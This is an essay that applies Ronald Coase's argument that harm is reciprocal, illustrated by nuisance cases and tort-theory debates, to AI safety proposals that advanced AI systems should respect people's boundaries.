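# Coase's reciprocity of harm and the boundaries of agents in AI safety

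## The question: who must give way when two activities conflict?

In work on AI safety, a boundary is whatever separates an agent, or what belongs to it, from the rest of the world, such as a person's skin, the fence round a yard, a firewall or a national border. Since 2022 several researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should respect the boundaries of people and groups, in the hope that this would keep people safe without requiring a full account of human values. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the British economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that harm is reciprocal. Preventing harm to one party harms the other, so someone has to decide which gives way. If Coase was right, a rule of respecting boundaries may depend on someone making that decision separately.

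In a hypothetical case, a homeowner asks an AI system to add a second storey to a house and to respect other people's boundaries. The system draws the plans, hires the builders, orders the materials and pays the bills. No brick or worker crosses the fence, but from early afternoon the new wall shades the vegetable bed next door, and the neighbour's tomatoes stop ripening.

Whether the system crossed a boundary depends on what belongs to the neighbour. If the neighbour owns only the soil and what grows in it, the system did not cross one, but if the neighbour also owns the sunlight that used to reach the bed, it did, because the wall blocks some of that light. Measuring the shadow and the lost crop precisely would not settle who owns the light. Leaving the wall unbuilt would not avoid the conflict either, because the homeowner would lose a bedroom. The afternoon sun reaches the tomatoes only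 through the air above the homeowner's land, so a neighbour who owns the light has some control over what the homeowner does there.

Courts have answered this question differently. In *Fountainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc* (1959), the District Court of Appeal of Florida considered a fourteen-storey hotel extension in Miami Beach that would shade the pool and sunbathing areas of the hotel next door on winter afternoons. The trial judge had halted construction solely on the ground that nobody may use property to injure another. The appeal judges reversed the order. They held that this maxim protects a neighbour's "lawful rights", not all of the neighbour's interests, and that American landowners have no right to light from across the property line unless a contract or statute gives them one. They said that anyone who wanted a different rule for Miami Beach should seek a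 change to the zoning ordinance.

English courts start from the opposite assignment, at least for buildings. Out-Law News (2025) reported on a nineteen-storey London office block that interfered with the rights to light of two neighbouring flats. The High Court refused to order the owner to demolish substantial parts of it. The judge did find that the loss of light was a nuisance, and awarded the neighbours £500,000 and £350,000 in place of an injunction, according to Maitland Chambers, in *Judgment handed down in Cooper v Ludgate House Limited* (2025). So the neighbours held the light in the sense that the developer had to pay for it, but the developer did not have to give it back. (Since the right attaches to buildings, it would probably not help the tomatoes.)

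Even under a strict theory of private property, someone must choose which activity gives way. Block (2014) draws a clear line in *A Collection of Essays on Libertarian Jurisprudence*. He would forbid anyone to cut off the sunlight that reaches an owner from directly above, but would let tall buildings block light that comes in from the side.

### Entitlements, assignments and the cost of trading them

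An entitlement is a recognised claim to do something, or to be free of something, that others must give way to. The homeowner wants an entitlement to build and the neighbour wants an entitlement to the sun, but for a wall of a given height only one of them can have theirs. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed built a law and economics framework around entitlements, which Fennell (2007) ranks with Coase's theorem as one of the two focal points in the economic analysis of property conflicts.

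A boundary assignment is a decision about which of two conflicting activities must yield, expressed as a line that may not be crossed. "The neighbour owns the light" is an assignment, and so is Block's rule about sideways sun. People speak of boundaries as things found in the world, like skin, but an assignment is something a person or institution makes. Much of the disagreement about the AI proposals is over how far boundaries found in the world can settle which activity must yield.

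Transaction costs are the costs of trading entitlements. Coase lists the steps involved: finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, bargaining, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. If all of this were free, the homeowner and the neighbour could trade the right to the light once they knew who held it, and the first assignment would mainly affect how much money each of them ended up with. When these steps are expensive, whoever is first assigned the right often keeps it.

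Some recent writers expect AI to make bargaining much less costly. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, writes that AI is collapsing the costs of bargaining. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines personal AI agents that settle disputes over noise, traffic and building in a split second. But bargaining would still need an initial assignment of rights. In one of Krier's examples, a developer wants to put an ugly building in a residential area, and the developer's agent has to find the price every homeowner would accept. This gives the homeowners a right to refuse, which Krier does not argue for. If the developer had the right to build, the same agents would instead collect money from the homeowners to pay the developer not to. Krier adds that a coalition which vetoes a project should reimburse the wider public for what it loses,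 which gives back part of the entitlement. Each of these arrangements assigns rights differently, and faster negotiation gives no reason to prefer one to another.

### The view that Coase attacked

In the garden case, most people would reason that A harms B, so A is the problem, and a court or government should restrain A, tax A or make A pay. Economists usually trace this view to Arthur Cecil Pigou of Cambridge. His book *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, compares an investment's marginal private net product with its marginal social net product. The first is what the last unit of resources yields to the investor. The second is what that unit yields to everyone, with losses to other people subtracted. When the two are equal, self-interest tends to maximize total output. When the private product is larger, investors put too much into the activity because some of the losses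 fall on other people.

In Pigou's main case of such a gap, A performs a paid service for B and in doing so damages other people, who have no practical way of making A pay. The shaded garden fits this closely because the homeowner pays the builders, and the neighbour, who had no part in the contract, loses the sun. Pigou's own list of "uncharged disservices" includes an owner whose building spoils the lighting of the houses opposite. Pigou suggested that the state could tax investments of this kind and pay bounties for those with good side effects. Where many people's interests affected one another, as in towns, Pigou wanted an authority with power to limit the height and density of buildings.

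According to Coase, most economists had concluded from this analysis that the factory owner should be liable for smoke damage or pay a tax equal to it, or that the factory should be kept out of residential districts. All three remedies are directed at the factory. Coase also objected to Pigou's use of the word "anti-social" for the disservices on the list, because one has to weigh the harm such actions do against the good before deciding whether they deserve the word.

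An oddity in Pigou's text supports the reply. Pigou lists factory smoke under unpaid services, not disservices, because an owner who spends money on preventing smoke benefits the whole town and gets nothing for it. The natural remedy would then be a bounty to the factory, whereas most later economists would have imposed a tax. Coase, who credits Francesco Forte with spotting this, thought that economists who noticed it would probably have recognised that the problem is reciprocal. Whether the owner owes the town clean air or can charge the town for it depends on who had the right to the air to begin with.

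The label "Pigouvian" is best read as shorthand for a position, not as the name of a school of economists who held it continuously. Medema's *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?* (2020) found that economists wrote almost nothing about spillovers of this kind between 1920 and the mid-1950s, and that Coase was the first to refer to a "Pigovian tradition" on the subject. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had described such harms before Pigou, but both hesitated to recommend state action because they feared it would do more harm than the spillovers.

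This position still appears in writing about AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an AI agent that places orders for a firm and so changes a vendor's order book, a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash. The book classes harm to these parties, who never agreed to the delegation, as an externality (a cost that falls on outsiders) and prescribes the usual remedies of liability and regulation. It treats tracing harm to an actor as a new complication. But including the rival's revenue is questionable. Pigou argued that it is a fallacy to charge an improved method of production with the losses of the older producers it undercuts, because buyers gain what those producers lose. Even someone who wants to tax harm must first decide which losses to charge for, and tracing effects to their causes is not enough to decide this.

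### Why AI safety researchers want boundaries

People disagree about what a good life is, and a developer who tried to build the answer into a powerful system would have to resolve those disagreements or override them. Far fewer people disagree about whether the system may stab, poison or imprison someone. A 2023 post, *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, quotes the view of David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, that defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings is "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values. Dalrymple's wider hypothesis is that human survival would be very likely if some set of features of the future, all understandable to humans, were kept near zero. Boundary violations are the leading candidates for those features. If engineers could locate people's boundaries in a model of the world, they could check a system's plans against them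 before it acted. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that boundaries will not cover all of safety and that clean air and water would probably need to be specified separately. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* describes the aim as bare-minimum safety, not full alignment.

### The objection, premise by premise

No published work appears to apply Coase's argument in full to these proposals, so the argument below is a reconstruction. The first premise is Coase's, and the rest apply it to an AI system under a rule to respect boundaries.

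1. Some activities conflict, so that protecting B from A's activity imposes a loss on A, and permitting A's activity imposes a loss on B.
2. The physical and causal facts of such a conflict do not settle which of the two must give way.
3. A rule against crossing boundaries therefore guides an AI system in such a conflict only if someone has already assigned the boundary.
4. Any assignment gives an entitlement to one party and denies it to the other.
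5. Choosing between assignments requires some ground, such as a law, a custom, a moral principle or a weighing of the losses, and adopting that ground is a substantive judgment.

Conclusion: where activities conflict, an AI system can respect boundaries only by relying on a substantive judgment about whose activity should yield.

In *Coase's Fable*, Guerra-Pujol (2025) calls the first premise an axiom or truism, which seems right in the weak sense used here. In *Reciprocal Causation*, Miceli (2024) gives reciprocity a stronger meaning, that the "arrow of causation" has no definite direction. The objection does not depend on this stronger reading. Nobody in the Florida case doubted that the tower caused the shadow, and the appeal judges still ruled for the tower's owner.

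The argument depends mostly on the second premise. It would fail if a test could identify who must yield without first assuming who owned what, because an AI system could then apply that test to the garden and act on the result. The test might be based on who sent matter across whose line, or on a measurement of how information gets into a person. A defender could also grant the second premise and answer the fifth by telling the system to follow local property law. The system would then have an instruction, and in Miami Beach, absent a zoning rule, the wall would go up. This also moves the judgment to the legislators and judges who made the law, and to whoever decided that the system should defer to them.

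The discussions of AI boundaries come close to this conclusion without mentioning Coase. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggests that someone may have to choose subjectively among several possible boundaries for property rights or the sovereignty of towns, because culture, law and custom set them differently in different places. The commenter guesses that preserving life may need no such choice, but then raises questions that make this less certain, including when a fetus gets its own boundary and how much alcohol one may feed someone before it counts as a violation.

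A more common complaint in these discussions is that crossing a boundary is sometimes right, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient. People who make this complaint assume they know where the boundary is and question whether to respect it. The two neighbours in the garden example disagree about where the boundary is.

The weak form of the objection is the conclusion above, that every boundary assignment contains a judgment. This alone does little to undermine the use of boundaries. Even protecting the victim of a knife attack involves a judgment, since it restrains the attacker, but that judgment is easy to make because hardly anyone disputes it. The strong form adds that assigning boundaries well, across all the conflicts a powerful system would meet, takes so much knowledge of what people value, and so much agreement among them, that boundaries save no work compared with a full account of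 human values.

The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. A planning authority that limits every house on a street to two storeys has already decided between people who want more bedrooms and neighbours who want sunlight for their tomatoes. The builder's AI system can follow the limit without knowing anything about either group. Someone who holds the strong form has to show that rules this easy to follow are rare or bad where it matters. The best evidence would probably come from conflicts that no authority has yet considered, which a very capable system might create in large numbers.

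## Coase's argument, 1959 to 1960

Coase came to the argument through interference between radio stations. Two stations that broadcast on one frequency in the same area spoil each other's signals, and in the 1950s most people thought this meant a government had to allocate frequencies. In "The Federal Communications Commission", a 1959 article on the American broadcasting regulator, Coase proposed a market instead. According to *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (Campbell and Klaes, 2016), the article treats frequencies much like plots of land, which people can buy and sell once someone has an exclusive right to them. Coase used an English case about a doctor and a confectioner to make the comparison. Economists at the University of Chicago were sceptical at first, but Coase defended the analysis before them, and they invited him to write it up more fully, which he did in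 "The Problem of Social Cost".

The 1960 article contains four claims, though Coase does not number them and readers often run them together.

1. Both parties cause the harm.
2. Restraining either party has a cost.
3. If bargaining were free, the final use of resources would not depend on who held the right.
4. Where bargaining is costly, the right should go wherever it makes the total value of production greatest.

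The third claim is the famous one, which the economist George Stigler later named the Coase theorem. The objection to the AI boundary proposals depends only on the first two claims, so it would be no weaker if the Coase theorem were useless in practice and the fourth claim were immoral. The second claim is the objection's opening premise. The first supports the premise that physical and causal facts do not settle who must yield, because if both activities are causes, finding a cause does not single out one party.

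### The wall and the fires

The clearest case for the first claim is *Bryant v. Lefever*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1879. The plaintiff and the defendants occupied adjoining houses of about the same height, which had not changed for thirty or forty years. The plaintiff could light a fire in any room without trouble. In 1876 the defendants took down their house and began to rebuild it. They raised a wall beside the plaintiff's chimneys far above its old height and stacked timber on their roof. The wall and the timber stopped the air from circulating freely, so smoke came back into the plaintiff's house whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40.

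The appeal judges reversed the award. Lord Justice Bramwell agreed that there was a nuisance but held that the plaintiff caused it by lighting a coal fire under a chimney too near the defendants' wall. He considered the defendants' house and timber harmless enough, and said the nuisance would end if the plaintiff stopped lighting fires, moved the chimney or built it higher. He reasoned that the plaintiff would clearly have been the cause if he had built the chimney after the timber went up, and that building it first made no real difference.

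Bramwell then added what he called "in truth the same answer", that if the defendants did cause the nuisance, they had a right to do so, because the plaintiff's claim to moving air was subject to their right to build. The first answer is about causes and the second is about rights, so they are the same only if the first depends on the second. Bramwell could treat the wall as part of the background because he had already decided that the defendants were free to put it there.

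Lord Justice Cotton reasoned instead that the defendants had only stopped the plaintiff's own smoke from leaving his property by a route he had no legal right to use, and had sent no smoke or vapour onto it themselves. He compared the plaintiff to a man who drains filth from his own land into a neighbour's, and whose neighbour may block the drain. isurv's *Bryant v Lefever*, a surveyors' summary of the case, gives the rule that no one may dictate how a neighbour builds with respect to the general current of air.

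Coase thought that both men caused the smoke, because the harm required both the fires and the wall. The man who lit the fires was the sole cause only if one takes the wall as given, as the judges did when they decided that its builder had a right to it. Taking the fires as given would just as easily make the wall the sole cause, which is presumably how the jury saw it.

Coase also imagines that the smoke had damaged the timber. The wall's owner would then have complained, and Coase had little doubt that the man who lit the fires would have lost, even though there could have been no damage without the timber. This variation fits Cotton's reasoning as well as Coase's, because the smoke would now have travelled onto a neighbour's property. So Coase's discussion of the case does not refute a rule that blames whoever sends something across the property line. It does defeat the simpler test of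 blaming whoever's conduct the harm depended on, because here the harm depended on the conduct of both men. Legal philosophers have since proposed tests that draw finer distinctions.

### Who was there first

The party who came first can lose such a conflict, as happened in *Sturges v. Bridgman*, also decided on appeal in 1879. Simpson (1996), a legal historian, reconstructed the facts from the affidavits. Frederick Bridgman, confectioner to the Queen, worked in a kitchen in Wigmore Street, London, where his father had run the same business. Two marble mortars stood in brickwork against the kitchen's party wall, one for 26 years and the other for fifty or sixty. A workman used them to crush sugar, almonds and sometimes meat.

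Octavius Sturges, a physician, took a house round the corner in Wimpole Street in 1865. The mortars did him no harm until 1873, when he built a consulting room in the yard behind the house, against Bridgman's kitchen. There he could hear and feel every blow, and the noise kept him from thinking and from listening to patients' chests. He sued, and the courts ordered Bridgman to stop.

Under English law, a defendant can acquire a right to do an unlawful thing by doing it for twenty years without complaint (London Law Map 2014). Bridgman had been pounding sugar for longer than that, but the Court of Appeal held that the noise had not been a nuisance until the consulting room existed, so the twenty years had barely begun. Bridgman's affidavit mentioned an invalid lady who, about thirty years earlier, had asked him not to use the mortars before eight in the morning. The judges thought her complaint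 too trifling to count. If he had disturbed her more, the twenty years might have started then, and he might have won.

The judges also gave a reason for not letting the earlier user win. They imagined a blacksmith's forge on an empty moor that houses later approach. If the smith gained a right to make noise just by starting first, the neighbouring land would permanently lose part of its use and value, and its owner could have done nothing to prevent this. But the smith could have taken enough land around the forge to keep the noise from annoying anyone. A rule favouring the first user would therefore have given that user some control over someone else's land.

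The law has not been consistent about this. According to London Law Map, lawyers often cite *Sturges* for the rule that a defendant cannot object that the claimant moved to the nuisance, but a 2014 Supreme Court decision, *Coventry v Lawrence*, casts doubt on whether this was ever good law. In *Bass v. Gregory* (1890), another of Coase's cases, long use did prevail. A pub ventilated its brewing cellar through a shaft into an old well in the yard next door, until the yard's owner blocked the well. Because the shaft was more than forty years old, and the yard's owners must have known from the smell what it was for, the judge presumed that someone had once granted the right and that the document had since been lost. The owner had to reopen the well and put up with the smell.

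*Bass* is also awkward for Cotton's reasoning, since the pub sent foul air onto its neighbour's land and still won. The judge distinguished the two cases because the pub's air ran in a defined channel, whereas the chimney in *Bryant* depended on air common to everyone. Coase says an economist might reply that the air moved all the same. He considers the presumption of a lost grant about as relevant to the economic problem as the colour of the judge's eyes.

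### Did the judges think in Coase's terms?

Coase believed that courts often recognised the reciprocal nature of these conflicts, even when they did not say so clearly. Simpson denied that the courts had done so in *Sturges*. The trial judge, Sir George Jessel, called it a clear case and saw no real dispute that the noise was a nuisance. The remaining question was whether Bridgman had acquired a right to make it. Neither the affidavits nor the judgments compared the value of the confectioner's work with that of the doctor's.

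Coase (1996) replied in the same journal with *Law and Economics and A. W. Brian Simpson*. According to Campbell and Klaes, he spent most of it distinguishing the competence of economists from that of lawyers, declining to defend the specific positions of his 1960 article, and complaining that Simpson had misunderstood the theory. They judge that nothing in the reply answers the criticism of his legal history, in which he had used a real case to illustrate a bargain that never happened.

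Campbell and Klaes side with Coase on the theory, however. Private nuisance law prevents only unreasonable interference, and what is reasonable depends on the neighbourhood. The appeal judges in *Sturges* observed that a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a wealthy residential address, would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey, a district of tanneries. Wimpole Street was filling with doctors. A directory that Simpson consulted lists physicians or surgeons at 38 of its 95 properties in 1878, whereas the street had only 19 physicians in 1871. Campbell and Klaes argue that the noise seemed so plainly a nuisance because the judges assumed the area's future lay in professional and residential use.

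Simpson rejected the idea that the case raised a zoning problem. The doctor and the confectioner were each in a suitable street, and the trouble arose because noise crossed from one kind of area into the other. But he accepted that judges have always expected neighbours to tolerate each other to some degree, and that a rough economic calculation has mattered in marginal cases. Campbell and Klaes regard this as agreeing with Coase in effect, because the important cases are the marginal ones.

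Their explanation seems plausible, although the evidence is indirect. The remarks about Bermondsey and the forge were replies to hypothetical examples from Bridgman's side, and no judge explained why the noise was a nuisance. The objection to AI boundaries holds on either view, because someone made a substantive judgment. The judges made it themselves if they weighed one use against the other, and earlier judges and legislators had made it for them if they merely applied existing rights, as Simpson thought.

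Another of Simpson's criticisms supports the objection. Coase lists doing nothing as one possible response to harmful effects, and is more suspicious of government regulation than of court decisions. Simpson points out that courts are also part of the state and cannot avoid a dispute by declining to act. For example, if a court leaves a smoky factory alone, it has decided that the neighbours must bear the smoke.

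### Cattle, crops and free bargaining

The third claim concerns what happens after someone has assigned the right. Coase imagines a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land with no fence between them. Crops sell for $1 a ton, and a fence around the farmer's land would cost $9 a year. The first three columns below give Coase's figures for the damage, and the last two follow from them.

| Steers kept | Total crop loss | Loss from the last steer | Cattle-raiser liable: least he must spend | Cattle-raiser not liable, three steers to start with: most the farmer would pay for this herd size |
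|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | – | $0 | $6 |
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $5 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $3 | $3 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 | $6 | $0 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 | $9 (the fence) | – |

If the cattle-raiser is liable, a third steer costs him an extra $3 in damages, and he will keep it only if it earns more than that after its other costs. With four steers he would put up a fence, because the fence costs $9 and the damages would total $10.

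If the cattle-raiser is not liable for crop damage and has three steers, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give one up. Keeping the third steer means turning down that money. A payment he forgoes is as much a cost to him as a payment he makes, so the third steer costs him $3 whether or not he is liable. Suppose it earns $2, a figure not in Coase's example. A liable cattle-raiser will not keep it, and one who is not liable will give it up for, say, $2.50 from the farmer. If it earns $4, the cattle-raiser will keep it in both cases.

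Coase concedes that a starting herd of three is arbitrary. If the cattle-raiser would otherwise keep four or more, the farmer would pay at most $9 to be rid of the cattle, because he could fence them out for that amount. But a reduction from three steers to two would still be worth $3 to the farmer. The starting point affects how much money changes hands, and the liability rule affects who pays it, but neither affects the final size of the herd.

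When people can bargain freely, a legal right lets its holder demand payment for stopping an activity, but it does not guarantee that the activity will continue. In another example, a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, and a cattle-raiser's herd does $3 of damage to it each year. The cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, so the farmer's profit is $2 with or without the cattle. The cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 for the land to lie idle, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. They therefore agree that the farmer will stop planting, although the law is on his side.

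Coase notes that even if bargaining were costless, the right would first have to be assigned to someone, and he calls the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. Campbell and Klaes quote his later complaint that people call the world without transaction costs "Coasean" when it was the world he had hoped to persuade economists to leave. Court cases and experiments now provide evidence on how often people actually trade such rights.

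### Where should the right go?

Because bargaining is costly, a right often stays with whoever first gets it. Coase therefore wants courts and governments to compare the total value of production under each arrangement and avoid the more serious harm, whichever party would suffer it.

In one example, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year in a district that had no smoke before. The government taxes the factory $100 a year for as long as it smokes. A device that prevents the smoke costs $90 a year to run, so the owner installs it and saves $10. But if the residents could avoid the damage for $40 a year, by moving away or taking precautions, it would be $50 a year cheaper for them to do so and for the factory to go on smoking. The owner would still install the device, having no reason to consider what the residents could do. Coase suggests that anyone who taxes the factory should, for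 consistency, also tax the residents for the costs their presence imposes on it.

Making the injurer pay can even stop an activity that is worthwhile on balance. Coase imagines a railway whose engines throw sparks onto neighbouring farms. One train a day provides services worth $150 a year, uses resources worth $50 and burns crops worth $60. A second train adds services worth $100 but uses another $50 of resources and burns another $60 of crops, a net loss of $10. Making the railway liable would prevent that loss, but farmers who receive full compensation have no reason to keep crops away from the line. Coase supposes that the damage would double as they planted more. Even with a single train, the railway would then face $50 in costs and $120 in compensation against $150 in revenue, so it would close.

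Without liability, the railway runs both trains and provides services worth $250. Coase subtracts $100 for the railway's resources, $120 for burnt crops and $160 for crops that farmers no longer grow, then adds back $150 for what the farmers' labour and materials produce elsewhere. Society is $20 better off than with no railway. Coase acknowledges that liability would be the better rule with other numbers. He objects that Pigou's followers asked whether the second train should run when they should have compared the two legal rules as a whole.

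These comparisons require a lot of information. Coase writes that an ideal smoke tax would depend on the total fall in the value of production, that calculating this would require detailed knowledge of individual preferences, and that he could not imagine how anyone would gather the data. An AI system that assigned boundaries by the fourth claim would need similar data for every conflict it encountered, so its developer would still face much of the work that boundaries were supposed to save.

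The fourth claim is also a value standard. Under it, a dollar lost by a resident counts the same as a dollar lost by a factory owner, regardless of what else either has, and $40 can measure the loss of a home. Someone who thinks people should not have to leave their homes to save a factory $90 might order the owner to install the device. That person rejects the fourth claim but can accept the first two, because the damage still depends on both the smoke and the people living in it, and the order still costs the factory $90.

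In section X, the last of "The Problem of Social Cost", Coase explains that he has measured value by the market because economists usually do. He adds that a choice between social arrangements should take account of their effects in all spheres of life, and cites the economist Frank Knight for the view that problems of welfare economics "must ultimately dissolve into a study of aesthetics and morals".

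### What an owner owns

The same section ends by describing land ownership as the right to carry out "a circumscribed list of actions", an idea that bears directly on boundaries. Economists, Coase writes, usually think of land as a physical thing that a business acquires and uses. The landowner's list might not include quarrying the land and taking it away, keeping everyone from crossing it, or putting up certain buildings. Coase thought that owners' rights would be limited under any system of law, because if everyone's rights were unlimited there would be no rights to acquire. The list can include the right to make smoke, and the cost of exercising that right is the clean air that somebody else loses.

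Simpson held a more absolute view of ownership. He quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who called property a "sole and despotic dominion", and said that the owner of a Picasso may refuse every offer for the painting and burn it. Campbell and Klaes reply that the owner may not throw it on a neighbour's bonfire, or burn it at home in a way that unreasonably interferes with the neighbour's enjoyment of their land. Even Simpson's owner therefore has the right to only a limited list of actions.

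For an AI system, finding a boundary and knowing what it forbids are therefore separate tasks, though this application goes beyond anything in Coase. This holds for a person's skin as much as for the garden fence. A system can find skin more easily than most property lines, but it cannot tell from the skin's position whether a stranger may smoke or play a drum nearby.

### How far does reciprocity extend?

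Besides his objection about legal history, Simpson argued more broadly that Coase's account distorts the everyday idea of causation and ignores the distinction people ordinarily draw between harms and costs. It also seems to leave endless remedies to consider. Sturges could have written his lectures elsewhere or sold the house to a deaf person, Bridgman could have retired, or both men could have killed themselves. Simpson's most serious example is sexual assault on the streets at night. Women object to the suggestion that they should prevent it by staying at home, and he asks whether their objection ought to be conclusive even if staying at home were the cheapest way to avoid the harm.

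Guerra-Pujol (2023), in *Coase's Parable*, takes up the same difficulty more sympathetically and asks whether victims might be as responsible as wrongdoers for what happens to them. The sequel, *Coase's Fable*, calls reciprocity an axiom, traces the idea to Coase's undergraduate years at the London School of Economics, and explores its limits.

If Coase's claim that harm is reciprocal means only that restraining someone harms that person, it probably has no limits, since this is true even of an attacker. An assault also would not have happened if the victim had been somewhere else. But neither point makes the victim responsible. Coase writes at one point that a man whose crops a neighbour's rabbits have eaten is "equally responsible" for the damage, which goes further than his argument supports. The objection to AI boundaries involves no claim about responsibility, so it does not depend on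 this statement.

People agree much less about the mortars than about an assault. Campbell and Klaes report that law students, when they first read *Sturges v. Bridgman*, tend to think the doctor caused the problem and struggle to see how the confectioner could have lost.

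## Attempts to identify the wrongdoer without assigning rights first, 1973 to 2016

People who don't know the law usually feel able to say who did what to whom. Starting in 1973, several lawyers and philosophers tried to turn that ability into a test for identifying the wrongdoer in a conflict. If such a test worked without first assuming who owned what, the objection to AI boundaries would lose its second premise.

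### Who hit whom?

The American legal scholar Richard Epstein proposed a test of this kind in "A Theory of Strict Liability" (1973). Under strict liability, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, whereas under a negligence rule they pay only if they were careless. A defender of strict liability therefore has to say which party caused the harm. If Coase was right that both did, the rule gives no reason to charge the injurer rather than the victim.

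Epstein answered that everyday causal statements have a direction, so "A hit B" means something different from "B hit A". He described four patterns in which one party acts and another suffers. A may apply force to B, frighten B, or compel B to hit C. A may also create a dangerous condition that later injures B, for example by storing explosives or by leaving a harmless object where someone will trip over it. Epstein noted that Coase himself wrote sentences whose subject and object play different roles. In Coase's farming example the cattle destroy the crops, and it would be odd to say that the crops did anything to the cattle.

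Epstein also had a moral argument. Defendants who had owned the damaged property would have borne the loss themselves, and he saw no reason for them to escape it because the property was someone else's. Bramwell, who later sat as a judge in the smoking chimney case, made a similar argument in 1862 about a railway whose trains burn down a neighbour's wood. Trains that the railway would not run if it owned the wood are not worth running. If it would run them anyway, they earn enough to cover the loss, and the railway ought to compensate the wood's owner.

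This argument is appealing, but it also works in reverse. If the wood's owner also owned the railway, she would bear the cost of every train she cancelled to protect her trees. Imagining a single owner helps to show whether the trains are worth more than the trees, but not which of two owners should bear the loss, unless one has already decided that the railway is doing something to the wood.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry made the best-known critique of Epstein's theory in *The Impossibility of General Strict Liability* (1988). He saw no reason why the grammar of subject and object should bear on causation, and he thought the distinction between them was a metaphor that itself needed explaining. He also argued that Epstein's causal patterns contain judgments about who behaved badly.

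In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case, a cricket ball hit a woman standing in a nearby road. Epstein wrote in 1986 that a court applying strict liability need only examine what happened between the ball leaving the bat and reaching her. But under his own rules, someone whose force sets off a dangerous condition has a defence against the person who created it. The court would therefore also have to ask whether the woman had created a danger to herself by standing there. Perry pointed out that this amounts to asking whether she was at fault, and that judging her conduct this way but not the defendant's would be inconsistent.

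Perry found a similar gap in Epstein's argument about compulsion. If A forces B to hit C, it seems clear that A should pay in the end. Epstein derived this from the fact that A compelled B and B did not compel A. Perry replied that this follows only if we add the premise that it is wrong to compel people to do such things.

Collisions are harder still, since "A hit B" and "B hit A" may both be true. Epstein broke the tie in several ways. If one party intended harm, that decided the case. He also treated blocking a right of way as a dangerous condition, so a driver with the right of way would presumptively win regardless of who was hurt. In a 1980 article, he gave a driver crossing a junction on a green light as an example of someone who had done nothing wrong. But the light protects that driver only because a traffic authority has given priority to whoever has a green light. Perry observed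 that traffic rules often solve problems of coordination. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same, so nobody could work out such a rule from the physics of a crash.

According to Perry, Calabresi argued in 1961 that the activity that causes an accident should bear its cost, but by 1965 he had already accepted that no formula, including one based on causation, could divide the cost among the activities involved.

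More than twenty years after Perry's article, Epstein (2011), in *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, replied that a rigorous conception of causation under strict liability is "neither logically impossible nor practically unworkable". He thought he could clarify the disputed steps without the usual test of whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. He may well be right, since a liability rule can be coherent and workable even if it takes rights of way from traffic law. In the same journal issue, Zipursky (2011), in *Richard Epstein and the Cold War in Torts*, defended the search for causal patterns but concluded that they require a normatively rich notion of responsibility, not a value-free one. If so, someone who uses the patterns has already made the kind of judgment they were supposed to replace.

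Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, traced much of the confusion to the difference between "a cause" and "the cause". A cause is anything that contributed to the result, while "the cause" usually means the contributing factor that the speaker holds responsible. Wright discusses the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail. The missing nail was clearly one of the causes, even though it may be absurd to hold it responsible.

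Wright divides legal responsibility into three questions: whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether the wrongful aspect of that behaviour contributed to the injury, and whether some principle excuses the defendant anyway. He regards only the second as causal. He accuses the economists of confusing causation with responsibility more than anyone else does, and he thinks nobody should be liable for an injury they did not cause. But in his scheme, causation alone cannot identify the wrongdoer. One needs to know whether any part of the homeowner's conduct was wrongful before asking whether the wrongful part shaded the tomatoes.

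### Crossing a line

Other writers began with the line around a person instead of the verb between two people. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pictures a line that encloses an area of "moral space" around each individual. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that natural rights fix the line's position, and Nozick notes that other thinkers fix it by other considerations. He then asks whether others may never cross the line, or may cross it if they pay full compensation. In this passage he takes the line's position as given.

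Two of Nozick's footnotes show that the line need not follow a physical border. In one, a debtor refuses to pay, so the creditor opens the debtor's wallet and takes the money. Nozick thinks this violates no property right. In the other, a rich enemy buys all the land around a person, who then cannot leave without trespassing. The enemy has not touched the person or the person's land. Nozick considers this a real difficulty for a libertarian theory, and deals with it through a limit on property transfers that he sets out later in the book.

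Murray Rothbard, an American economist and libertarian theorist, argued in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) that the law should forbid only concrete, physical invasions of another's person or just property. He thought legal writers had done much mischief by replacing invasion with the vague idea of harm. If Bob wins the woman Jim was about to marry, he may hurt Jim badly, but he has not invaded Jim's person or property. A firm that brings out a better razor blade reduces the value of its rival's business, but Rothbard would give the rival no claim. In his view, owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value, which depends on what other people choose to pay.

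The economist Roy Cordato defends a similar rule, partly because judges cannot know which assignment of rights is efficient. Cordato (2000), in *Chasing Phantoms in a Hollow Defense of Coase*, argues that costs are subjective, so nobody can add up or compare different people's losses. To find the efficient assignment between a railway and a wheat farmer, a judge would need to know the efficient outcome in next year's bread market, whereas finding out whether sparks crossed onto the farmer's land takes far less information. Even someone who thinks people can sometimes compare losses should count this as an advantage of the rule.

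Rothbard acknowledges that the test depends on the word "just" in his phrase "just property". He writes that a ban on interfering with A's property implies that A's title to it is just. He derives titles from the principles that people own their own bodies and that whoever first occupies and uses an unowned resource becomes its owner, which he calls homesteading. He also criticizes economists who present efficiency as value-free when it is an ethical standard. Rothbard openly makes a substantive judgment about who owns what, then uses the physical test to identify who has violated that ownership.

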